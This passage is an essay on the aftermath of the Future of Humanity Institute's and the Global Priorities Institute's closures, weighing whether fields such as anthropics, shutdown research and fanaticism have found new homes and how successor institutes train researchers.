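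Three days after FHI closed, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, a friend of Sandberg's who had visited its offices only twice, wrote on his blog that it had been "a uniquely powerful and creative research environment". He hoped that its people and ideas would flourish at the institutes it had helped to inspire, and named four: GPI (which closed fifteen months later), Stockholm's Mimir Center, the American Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

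Sandberg joined the Mimir Center, which is part of the Institute for Futures Studies, not a university. It is unclear whether anyone there is working on anthropics or decision theory in 2026.

A contributor quoted in *What we did well*, a part of Sandberg's history, thought founding another FHI would be difficult. FHI proved that such an institute was possible, and its intellectual culture has spread to other groups. But the contributor doubted that an administrator could reproduce FHI by copying its structure, and compared such an attempt to a cargo cult. Sandberg concluded that anyone who tries should first ask which important topics the new organisation should work on.

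The Future of Humanity Institute, however, argued in its closing statement that research on its subjects no longer depended on it. Topics that had once survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department" now had support from AI companies, government agencies, non-profits and specialised academic centres. This claim may still be true, although the institute was closing against its director's wishes and had a reason to present its record this way.

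Vivalt made a more general argument in December 2024, when she was about to leave GPI. Universities like to employ a variety of specialists, so they seldom hire several people who work on the same question. Most experts on any subject are therefore scattered, and they collaborate through workshops and joint papers. An institute staffed mainly by postdocs misses most of them, and its own postdocs eventually become faculty elsewhere. She concluded that most of a successful institute's long-run influence has to come through other universities, so she welcomed the spread of the work beyond GPI.

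These views are compatible. Häggström mourned FHI and listed its successors in the same post. Toby Ord organised a wake for FHI even though he thought there were more than enough reasons for it to close.

The claim in FHI's closing statement holds up well for shutdown, which now has researchers at universities, a non-profit and a leading AI company, but not for anthropics, where the only confirmed employers are a statistics department and an astronomy institute whose members became interested for their own reasons. The statement covered all of FHI's subjects, including AI governance and pandemics, so it could be broadly right but wrong about some of the smaller ones.

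Anthropics also provides evidence against the idea that researchers need to be in one place, because working near each other may help people to have ideas without making them check each other's work. *Anthropic Shadow* appeared in 2010, and Thomas's reply came out only in September 2024. For six of those years, FHI and GPI were part of the same Faculty, and for much of that time they shared a building. If Thomas is right, a mistake about how to estimate the risk of extinction survived for years among people who could easily have discussed it in person.

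The fanaticism papers are the best evidence for Vivalt's prediction, since Tarsney and Wilkinson took the subject with them to their new universities. But they did much of their work on it while GPI employed them as researchers, so their careers show both how the field could outlast the institute and what the institute contributed.

Vivalt was also describing how GPI should work, and she expected it to keep supplying ideas and bringing people together. Scattered experts need someone to organise workshops. GPI held 20 workshops in seven and a half years, and LSE's first will take place more than sixteen months after GPI closed.

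The more lasting problem is the supply of new researchers. Two four-year posts train one philosopher every two years on average, while an institute with 15 researchers on four-year contracts would train nearly four a year. This comparison overstates the difference, because some of GPI's 15 were senior or worked in economics, and Toronto's new postdocs will add researchers in the philosophy of AI. Still, people who now have permanent posts can keep these debates going for decades, but students who want to join them have far fewer places to start. If LSE's two postdocs begin on time, their contracts will end in 2031.
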